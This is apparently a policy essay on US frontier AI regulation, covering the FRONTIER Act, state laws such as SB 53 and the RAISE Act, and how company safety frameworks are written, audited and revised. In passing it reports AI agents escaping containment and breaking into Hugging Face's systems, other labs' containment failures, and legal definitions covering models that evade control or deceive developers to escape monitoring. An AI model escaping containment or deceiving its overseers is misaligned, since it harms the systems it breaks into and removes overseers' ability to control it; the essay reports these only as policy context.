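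Competition between creators might have a similar effect. A specialist that must meet a legal standard saves money by starting from a safer model, which gives it a reason to consider safety when choosing a supplier. The game has only one creator, and the revised paper leaves open what happens when several compete. Tsoy finds that competing application builders tend to spend more on safety than is best for the industry's profits. This also suggests that the rules are less likely to backfire, though the finding doesn't cover catastrophic risks.

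For a weak rule to backfire and reduce safety, customers must also be willing to pay for safety. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, notes that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign. If buyers won't pay for safety, firms supply none without a law, so a weak rule has none to reduce. Backfiring therefore threatens mainly the kinds of safety that the market already rewards, such as accurate medical summaries. Customers pay little to prevent a model from helping a stranger build a weapon, so for risks like this one, a rule that binds only specialists is more likely to be useless than harmful.

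### Regulating use alone

Some people would nevertheless regulate only the use of AI, for good reasons. The same model can be used in a medical screening tool and a grammar checker, and Laufer and colleagues accept that the dangers of the screening tool may have little to do with the grammar checker. The firm that builds the screening tool knows its patients and doctors, while the firm that trained the model may not know that the tool exists. Rules on use can therefore be more specific than rules on development can be.

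Rules on use also apply to models whose developers are outside the regulator's jurisdiction. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. An American hospital could run such a model on its own computers, though no American duty on developers would have applied to the model's training. A rule on medical software would still bind the hospital's supplier. In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos (2026) objects to licensing frontier models on similar grounds. He thinks licensing would bind law-abiding American companies while open-weight capabilities spread beyond the reach of licensing.

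Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, points out that developers don't train a separate model for each state, so one state's rule on training changes the product for the whole country. A school district's policy on when teachers may use AI, by contrast, affects only that district. He also worries that early rules on development could entrench the large companies best able to comply with them, and that mistakes would be hard to reverse.

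Frazier's argument supports leaving use to the states more than leaving development unregulated, because he wants the federal government to have exclusive authority over development. But his draft bill would block most state rules on development for three years, and it generally treats fine-tuning for local purposes as use. If Congress passed no development rules in that time, specialists would face new state duties and creators would face few, the arrangement that backfires in the game. The draft keeps general laws such as product liability in force, which would give creators some reason not to cut back.

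In the game, regulating use alone can work if the specialist faces a strict threshold. If the finished product must reach a safety level of 1 and the law sets no requirement for the creator, safety doubles, just as it does when the law binds both. The creator even does slightly more than it would with no rule, because otherwise the specialist would drop out and there would be no revenue to share. However, the specialist earns nothing. Real firms need some profit to stay in business, so such a strict rule would probably drive small companies out of the market.

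A legislature that regulates only use should therefore set its standards above what products in each field already achieve. A single standard for every field is risky because it may be too low for some of them, as the threshold of 1.2 was for two of the three specialists in the illustration. Medical software, legal software and customer-service chatbots would each need their own standard, and regulators would have to raise these standards as products improved to keep them from becoming too weak.

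Legislators may prefer to start with a weak rule and strengthen it later. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the evidence unclear on whether weak rules prepare the way for stronger ones or reduce support for them. The European Union's experience shows that adding upstream duties later is possible but awkward. Its AI Act originally covered only AI systems with a specific intended purpose, and legislators added duties for general models after the release of ChatGPT, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" still refers only to systems, although the duties for models rely on it.

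Even a strict law on use would miss harm that occurs before anyone adapts a model. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, complain that the media call both laws on deepfakes and laws on rogue AI systems "AI legislation". A deepfake law can punish the person who makes or spreads the video. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were still with their developer, so there was no firm adapting the model for a law to regulate. LawAI (2026) lists Anthropic, Meta and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute among the organisations that reported serious containment failures of their own that summer.

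## Setting the national minimum standard

A law that binds developers directly could apply to cases like the Hugging Face break-in if its definitions cover both the company and the event. Drafters of a national minimum standard must decide which developers it covers, which risks count, what form the duties take and who can change them later. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, is a useful example because its sponsors made all four choices in detail.

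LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lori Trahan summarised a revision on 19 November, but its text was still unpublished on 29 November, so the July version was the only complete one. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

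### Which developers the floor covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The total includes any fine-tuning or other substantial modification the developer adds later, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. The act groups companies into tiers by size, and each larger tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

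| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each model it releases; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department; summarise the risks of internal use, usually every three months |
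| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor |

A company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to move up a tier. Because the thresholds are three-year totals, about $17 million a year is enough to meet the revenue threshold for the "large" tier, so spending will probably decide most cases. In the bill's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, argued that tying coverage to research spending spares smaller companies unnecessary paperwork.

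California's SB 53 classifies a frontier developer as large based only on revenue, if it took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York has since adopted the same test for its RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a third approach, which Anthropic prefers. The company's policy framework, the basis for a draft bill it has shared with Congress, would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

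These tests can give different results. Imagine three companies that have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose finances stay the same from year to year. The first is a laboratory with no product or revenue that spends $1.2 billion a year on research. The second is an AI company that earns $200 million a year and spends $400 million. The third is a retailer with $20 billion in annual sales that spends $200 million a year on AI and earns $100 million from it.

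| Company | Large under the FRONTIER Act? | Large in California and New York? | Covered by Anthropic's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product | No | No | Yes |
| Growing AI company | Yes | No | No |
| Retailer | No | Yes | No |

The laboratory is the most worrying case. All its work is internal, where outsiders see least, yet neither the FRONTIER Act nor the state laws would require it to write a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would require it to report serious incidents but never to publish a report on a model, because that duty begins only when a developer makes a model available to someone else. Placing developers in the "large" tier if either their revenue or their spending is high enough would close this gap.

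### Capable models below the threshold

Computing power is a convenient threshold because a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But it measures an input to the model rather than what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less computing power.

One way is *knowledge distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then uses its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10^25. The small model may be almost as good at finding security holes in software, but training it took only a fifth of the computing that would make it a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention the computing used to train the larger model. The company would still have duties because of its large model,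 but a rival that trained a small model on the large one's public answers might have none.

The original text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined knowledge distillation. It also identified large developers by their computing costs, which had to exceed $5 million for a single frontier model and $100 million in total. The final law adopted California's coverage criteria instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

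Better training methods have a similar effect. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A regulator would then need to lower the threshold to keep covering the same danger. The FRONTIER Act creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must consider advances in efficiency when reviewing the thresholds every two years but may only raise them. Raising them makes sense if computing becomes so cheap that companies well behind the frontier pass 10^26 with harmless models. It is at least as likely that dangerous models will fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could lower them in response.

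The European Union can more easily regulate smaller models that pose a systemic risk because, as CSIS notes, its thresholds are lower than the American ones and it can also designate models that fall below them. But this means a developer below the threshold can't be sure that it will stay outside the rules. Tying designation to published test results would reduce that uncertainty, though somebody would first have to test the smaller models.

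### Which risks count

The FRONTIER Act defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- provide help, not publicly available, in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
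- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is already public in a similar form elsewhere, and it doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage. Both exclusions seem reasonable, because without them a developer might be held responsible for chemistry that anyone can find in a library, or for an ordinary drop in the stock market.

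The limit to a "single incident" matters more. If a model commits 30 separate thefts of $100 million each, the total loss is $3 billion, but each theft is far below the $1 billion threshold. A developer could argue that its framework need not address this danger. The state laws have the same limit. A June discussion draft of the federal bill did not, as FPF points out, but the sponsors had added it by July.

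Other dangers are missing because the drafters chose a short list. ARI's blueprint includes large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research, and the FRONTIER Act names neither. According to CSIS, the European Union covers manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental harm. A short list lets companies and inspectors concentrate on dangers they have some idea how to test for, but it may also draw their attention away from new ones. Lau and colleagues cite Politico's report that Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

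Developers must report *critical safety incidents*, a separate category with a lower threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, these include unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in whatever the damage, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". FPF explains that the state laws generally require actual injury or loss, but also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The July bill covers that case too, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

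### Three forms of duty

Once a law has named a danger, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, it can require developers to follow a procedure, reach a measured result or keep the risk below a certain level.

A procedural rule might require the developer to test the model at fixed points in training, record the results and have a senior manager approve the next stage. An inspector can check this from the company's files, and the company can choose tests that suit its own model. But it can choose a test so easy, or a danger level so high, that no model fails. Most of the FRONTIER Act's requirements for frameworks are procedural. The framework must include information on how the company sets its own risk thresholds, assesses its models against them and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. California's law similarly requires a description of how the company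 "approaches" each subject, according to the text in the legal database Counsel Stack.

A performance rule sets the required result and lets the company choose the method. It might require a model to refuse 99 percent of a standard set of questions about weapons. This gives companies a clear target, but the score measures safety only indirectly. If each request has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the refusals, somebody who tries 200 times has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Developers can also train a model to do well on familiar questions without making it safer in other ways, and the questions go out of date as models gain new abilities. Test scores are also harder to interpret when nobody understands the model's behaviour. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation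 Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, warns that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

The third kind of rule limits the risk itself. A legislature might require the chance of a catastrophe to stay below one in 100,000 a year. This kind of rule is the closest to what the public wants, and it covers dangers that nobody has thought to test for, but a breach would be hard to prove. Baker Botts notes that the incidents AI companies have disclosed have not caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. There is therefore no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Any estimate would rest on expert judgment, and a developer could look for experts who think the risk is small.

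The FRONTIER Act applies a version of this rule to very large developers. Assessors must judge whether each of these companies has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3 percent, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails. Few assessors could confidently tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent risk.

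The test is also more lenient than it sounds. Suppose the developer of the passing model could spend $100 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk and prevent $5 billion in expected damage. The model passes without the safeguard because its benefits already exceed its risks. A very useful model could therefore pass despite being much more dangerous than an ordinary one. A stricter test would also require every precaution that costs less than the expected damage it would prevent.

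A sensible minimum standard would probably combine required procedures, a few measured results, and a general duty to limit risk. The procedures produce the evidence that outsiders need, the measured results stop companies from choosing worthless tests, and the general duty covers what the tests miss. The FRONTIER Act requires procedures from large developers and applies a risk test to very large ones. The Act itself sets no measured results, but the government could add some through the regulations on frameworks.

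### What state law already requires

Much of the federal bill would be familiar to companies that comply with state law. The table compares the bill with the three state laws. FPF examined the Illinois law, SB 315, while it awaited the governor's signature, so that row describes the version the legislature passed.

| Law | Coverage | Framework | Incident reports | Start date or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
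| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 operations; large developers have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Large developers must write, publish and follow one; federal regulations set minimum requirements | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Proposed; frameworks due a year after enactment at the earliest |
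| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; large developers have over $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers must write, publish and follow one | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Large developers must write, publish and follow one | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Models above 10^26 operations; a revenue test for large developers | Close to California's requirements | 72 hours | Enacted in 2026 |

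New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's remaining 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's 15 days. In practice, a company that operates in both states will have to meet the shorter deadline from January 2027.

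California law also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a confidential channel for large developers to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. New York and Illinois require large developers to file information about their ownership, FPF reports. The FRONTIER Act includes versions of both duties. On the content of frameworks, it mainly adds the power to set national minimum requirements, which would let officials reject a plan that addresses every listed subject but does so poorly.

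### Floors that are too low or too high

Companies often do exactly what the law requires. In the five-developer game, a floor of 6 raised each developer's effort from 1 to 6. A low floor can make things worse in the same game.

Suppose customers reward safer developers strongly enough that each chooses an effort of 6 without any law. The government then sets a floor of 3 and publishes a list of companies that comply. If customers now look only at the list, a developer gains no business by doing more than 3, so every developer drops to 3 and its payoff falls from 42 to 25.5. No developer can profitably return to 6 alone, because customers no longer notice the difference.

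This depends on customers treating compliance as proof of safety, and some large buyers would surely look further. Customers also probably do little to reward protection against catastrophic risks, so a minimum standard would displace less pressure from them. It could still weaken pressure from journalists, employees and politicians, because a company that meets a federal standard has an easy answer when they ask it to do more.

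The wording of the duty can make this worse. The FRONTIER Act requires frameworks to incorporate "widely-accepted" approaches and best practices, and California's law refers to best practices the industry agrees on, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). If the legal standard is whatever most companies already do, and every company does only the minimum, none has a reason to improve. Regulators need another source of higher standards, such as their own testing or lessons from past incidents.

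A minimum standard set at the level of current practice still has some value, because it makes it illegal for developers to fall below that level. American state laws have roughly followed this approach. CSIS finds that the modest state bills that became law mirror what the industry already does. California's earlier SB 1047 would have gone further, requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placing duties on companies that supply computing power, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

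A high floor, by contrast, can weigh most heavily on small companies, because many compliance costs don't shrink with the size of the company. If secure computers and specialist staff cost $30 million a year, they take 0.3 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and 60 percent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Delay can be just as expensive. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November 2026 bill that would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to adopt the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. A company that spends $50 million a month and has nothing else to sell would spend about $100 million during a 60-day wait, while an established rival could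 keep selling its previous model.

The 10^26 threshold exempts ordinary startups, and the tiers spare smaller frontier developers the heaviest duties. The companies at risk of exclusion are therefore those trying to join the leaders, who already need hundreds of millions of dollars to do so. Losing some of them might even reduce the pressure to race, if Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are right that having more firms leads to more spending on speed and less on safety. But it would also leave customers with fewer suppliers and give the largest companies a reason to support expensive rules, whether or not those rules made anyone safer.

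### Who updates the floor

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to publish a proposal, consider public comments, and issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks. The regulations must cover every subject that the Act requires a framework to address, and the Under Secretary must review them at least once a year. The same deadline applies to rules on licensing assessors and rules on which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties.

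This is an ambitious schedule for an office that doesn't exist yet. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the regulations would be due by 28 December, and companies that already qualified as large would have to publish their frameworks by 1 July 2028. Agencies often take longer than 180 days to complete such a rule. The companies' deadline would stay the same even if the government missed its own, so companies might write their first frameworks without knowing the minimum requirements. Officials would then have to make them rewrite the frameworks or accept them as written.

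The Under Secretary could write strict regulations, such as requiring every framework to include particular tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, or could do little more than repeat the Act's list of subjects. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which would encourage companies to challenge a strict reading in court. The summary also states that frameworks must conform to the regulations, but the part of the bill that creates the duty to write a framework doesn't mention the regulations. A revised text should remove that doubt.

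New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, Davis Wright Tremaine reports. California's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, according to the governor's office, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. New York can therefore respond to a new danger more quickly and easily than California can, but a future administration can also loosen New York's rules just as quickly and easily.

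Sponsors can revise a bill quickly before it passes. In the seven weeks between the June draft and the July bill, Obernolte and Trahan cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and ended the full exemption for developers with less than $50 million in revenue. After enactment, the Under Secretary could tighten the requirements for frameworks but could not add a danger to the definition of catastrophic risk. If manipulation or the automation of AI research became the main concern in 2029, Congress would have to pass another law to add it. According to FPF, the June draft would have required yearly official recommendations on whether to update key definitions, but the July summary lists no such duty.

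## How a company's safety framework becomes accredited

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could start working under its safety framework as soon as it published it. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would apply from the start, but no official would have to read the framework first. A framework becomes accredited only when a public body or a licensed assessor has examined it and found that it meets the national minimum standards. Laws and bills differ on whether anyone examines frameworks and on what happens when one fails.

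### Why companies write their own rules

In 1982, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite used the term *enforced self-regulation* for the idea that companies should write rules for the state to enforce. He and the American law professor Ian Ayres developed the idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under this model, each company writes rules for its own operations, and a public agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company's compliance staff monitor the work and must tell the agency if managers overrule them. The state can prosecute a company that breaks its own rules.

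The main argument for this arrangement is that companies know their own risks best. An AI developer knows how it trained a model, which tools the model can use and where earlier safeguards failed. It can also rewrite a rule much faster than a legislature can. Braithwaite acknowledged that the agency would have to read many sets of rules, and that companies might draft them to evade the purpose of the law. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so the volume of rules is a small problem. Evasion is probably a worse problem than in most industries, because few officials know enough to recognise a weak test.

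A regulator can require a factory to install a particular filter, limit the smoke that leaves its chimney, or make it study its hazards and write a plan for controlling them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) favours the third approach where firms differ a lot and regulators can't easily measure results. Frontier AI meets both conditions, since developers train and test their models differently and nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe.

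But if regulators can't measure results, they will also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. Knowing about a risk also doesn't give a company a reason to reduce it. In the five-developer game, every developer knows exactly what safety is worth and still chooses an effort of 1, although 10 would be best for them all. If one of these developers wrote its own rules and nobody checked them, it would presumably promise an effort of about 1.

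### From first draft to withdrawal

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a very large developer would have to write and publish its framework within a year of the law's enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as a large developer, whichever is later. The framework would have to include the company's risk thresholds and explain how the company uses outside testers, protects its model weights, responds to incidents and makes its staff follow the framework.

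The company must also register with the Commerce Department every year and pay a fee. It may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration, but the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a registration form. The form covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not its safety framework. ARI would instead have companies file their frameworks with the regulator, which would publish them all in a catalogue.

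An outside auditor then reports once a year on whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework. A licensed outside assessor also judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate, and reports at least every six months. Developers that are large but not very large get only the audit.

After each assessment report, the company has 14 days to describe the corrective steps it has taken or plans to take. The assessor has another seven days to state whether those steps are adequate. By day 30, the company must send the Under Secretary its framework, the main findings and the assessor's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. No official accepts or rejects the framework, so the closest the company gets to accreditation is a favourable opinion from its assessor.

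A company can amend its framework whenever it likes, but it must publish a justification within 30 days after any material change. It could weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish its justification on 31 March. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, but the bill doesn't require the company to announce the change in advance.

A large developer may not simply withdraw its framework, because the law requires it to have one. But an assessor can in effect withdraw its approval. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the assessor must report this within seven days. The company has 21 days from receiving the report to tell the Under Secretary how it will respond. Meanwhile it may keep using the model unless the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order, which is allowed only when there is an imminent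 catastrophic risk.

### Four degrees of public control

The lightest form of control requires a company to publish a safety framework and comply with it. California, New York and Illinois take this approach, and only Illinois requires a third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a similar model statute that requires the framework to cover more, including the conditions under which a company will stop training. Under it, the Federal Trade Commission would treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice. Laws like these let officials punish a company for leaving out its danger thresholds but generally not for setting them too high.

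At the next level of control, frameworks must also meet minimum requirements that a regulator sets by rule. The FRONTIER Act and its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, both take this approach. The Great American AI Act, a June draft, had licensed auditors check every six months whether companies complied with their plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It also authorised the Commerce Department to set minimum quality standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, made those rules mandatory and added the separate judgment of adequacy for very large developers.

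ARI's blueprint also relies on minimum standards but goes further than either bill, because government examiners would judge every covered framework against those standards. If the examiners disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the company would have to halt further development or deployment until the dispute was settled.

The European Union relies on a common code, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission and representatives of the member states then judged it an adequate way to comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a company writes a framework, gives it to the Commission's AI Office and submits a report on each model around the time of release. The company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and it may not go ahead with a model whose risk exceeds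 that level.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Act's duties still apply to Meta, as they do to every provider that sells a covered model in the EU. Signing gives a company an agreed way to show that it complies. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and may take their commitments into account when it sets fines, while other companies should expect more requests for information. The Commission judged the code adequate, not each signatory's framework, so a signatory can still write a poor framework and the AI Office has to identify its faults.

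Prior approval is the strictest form of control, and none of the three state laws, the FRONTIER Act or the EU rules requires it before a developer trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. Gottheimer's November bill comes closest, with an NSA review before release, but the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

| Degree of control | Who judges whether the framework is good enough? | Laws and proposals |
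|---|---|---|
| Publish and comply | Nobody is required to | California, New York, Illinois; Ball's model statute |
| Meet minimum contents set by rule | Officials who enforce the rule; under the FRONTIER Act, also a licensed assessor for very large developers; under ARI's blueprint, government examiners for every framework | FRONTIER Act; the June draft, if Commerce had set standards; ARI's blueprint |
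| Follow a code that the authority has judged adequate | The company at first; the AI Office can challenge it | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| Obtain approval before acting | The authority | None of the above; Gottheimer's bill is closest |

American practice has at times been stricter than American law. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration intervened over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The FRONTIER Act would restrict such interventions. According to the summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. Officials would have to give reasons for each order, and the company could challenge it in court.

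### Writing a clause that a company can breach

Every degree of control works better if frameworks contain promises that somebody can check. Suppose a company writes in its framework, "We will test our models for biological risks and apply appropriate safeguards before deployment." An auditor could hardly ever find a breach, because a single informal test would be enough, the company decides which safeguards are appropriate, and "deployment" might not include use by the company's own engineers.

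ARI wants thresholds stated as model behaviour or test results. Ball adds named roles, criteria for proceeding and a separation between the people who test a model and the people who build products from it. With invented figures, a clause that follows this advice might read:

> Before anyone outside the testing team uses a new model, the head of testing will run a trial in which 80 people without biological training plan a laboratory task. Forty will use the model and 40 will use only internet search. Outside experts will mark the plans out of 100 without knowing who used the model. If the group with the model scores on average more than 10 points higher, nobody outside the testing team may use the model until its safeguards block at least 99 percent of a fixed set of 1,000 dangerous requests. The head of testing, who does not report to the product team, must confirm this in writing. The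 company will send all results to its assessor within five working days.

An assessor can check the company's records against this clause. If engineers started using the model on 3 March and the trial ended on 17 March, the company has breached the clause, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The company has also breached it if the gap was 12 points and the company gave its staff access to the model after the safeguards blocked only 985 of the 1,000 requests.

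Under this clause, a trial of this size can still miss a real danger by chance. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points and the model really adds 15 points, the trial will measure a gain of 10 or less about 13 percent of the time. If the company may run three trials and rely on the lowest result, its chance of avoiding the safeguards for this model rises to about 35 percent. The clause should therefore require the company to count every trial. It could also require the safeguards unless the trial rules out a gain above 10 points, so that running a small trial would no longer help the company.

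A clause can be precise but inadequate. If the company raised the threshold from 10 points to 60, an auditor could check the clause just as easily, but almost no model would trigger it, and the company would pass a compliance audit every year.

### How companies have changed their own frameworks

Most of the evidence on AI safety frameworks comes from voluntary ones. The best-known change to one is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

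OpenAI had allowed for a similar retreat a year earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both changes fit the five-developer game, in which a company that spends 6 on safety while its rivals spend 1 gets a payoff of −3. But they don't prove that voluntary frameworks achieve nothing, and Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public two months after its rewrite. It is hard to say how much the frameworks changed these companies' behaviour, because there is no group of similar developers without frameworks to compare them with.

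California's law was already in force when Anthropic rewrote its policy, but it allowed the change. A company may make a material change to its framework as long as it justifies the change within 30 days, and the FRONTIER Act would set the same rule. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California. A company can thus keep an ambitious policy that it may change at will, alongside a more modest document that sets out what it has to do.

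In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so it falls short of even the lightest of the four degrees of control. Because rivals made their promises together, each has less reason to fear that restraint will leave it behind than it would if it had adopted a policy alone. But a company that quietly breaks its promise still gains an advantage, and the accord sets no legal penalty for doing so.

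### Does any law require adequate safety?

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI says it could find no law or proposal that requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks of frontier AI. This seems right for the three state laws, which mainly require a company to describe its approach and follow it.

In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice forbids signatories to proceed when they find a risk unacceptable. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the prohibition.

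The FRONTIER Act is the hard case because it sets a benchmark of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Fathom, which supports the Act, argues that the bill holds both companies and their assessors accountable to one public standard of adequate mitigation. The bill requires someone to judge whether mitigation is adequate, at least for very large developers, but it doesn't clearly require those developers' mitigation to be adequate.

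Suppose an assessor finds that a model's safeguards against cyberattacks fall below the benchmark and recommends delaying the release. The company replies that it will make a small improvement and release the model anyway. The assessor calls this inadequate. The company forwards that opinion to the Under Secretary, publishes the summary and releases the model on schedule.

Read literally, the U.S. House bill lists no penalty for falling below the benchmark, so the company has probably done nothing that carries one. The bill does penalize very large developers for failing to hire an assessor, denying the assessor access, missing a report or misleading the government. If the company had filed its response ten days late, it could owe up to $10 million.

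The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap. The rules on assessors must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which could allow officials to order a developer to fix problems an assessor finds. But the phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing assessors, so a court might read it as covering only the assessors' own failings. The Secretary could also issue an emergency order, but only for an imminent risk, which a model with inadequate safeguards may not pose.

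ARI's claim is therefore right about penalties under the FRONTIER Act, but it understates the value of an independent opinion that the company has to publish, which would give customers, investors and courts evidence they don't have now. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, objects that companies would do their own cost-benefit analysis of releasing a risky model. The company would decide first, but the assessor would then check its judgment, perhaps months after the release.

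Congress could make it a violation to release or use a model after an assessor finds its safeguards inadequate. That would give a private firm something close to a veto over a product worth billions of dollars. Congress could instead require the Under Secretary to decide within a fixed time after the assessor's finding, which would leave the final judgment to an official.

### The case for freedom to revise

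Developers already accept some regulation. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, sees support for disclosure and third-party audits among both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Specifying what safety frameworks must contain is more contentious.

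The best argument for letting companies revise their frameworks is that today's tests will go out of date. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that criteria written into law now could become misguided or stop applying to future systems. He adds that the model may no longer be the right thing to regulate if customers change it heavily after release. Requiring approval for each revision can also delay improvements. If every amendment needed 60 days of review, a company that discovered that a new attack defeated its safeguards would have to wait that long to change its rules.

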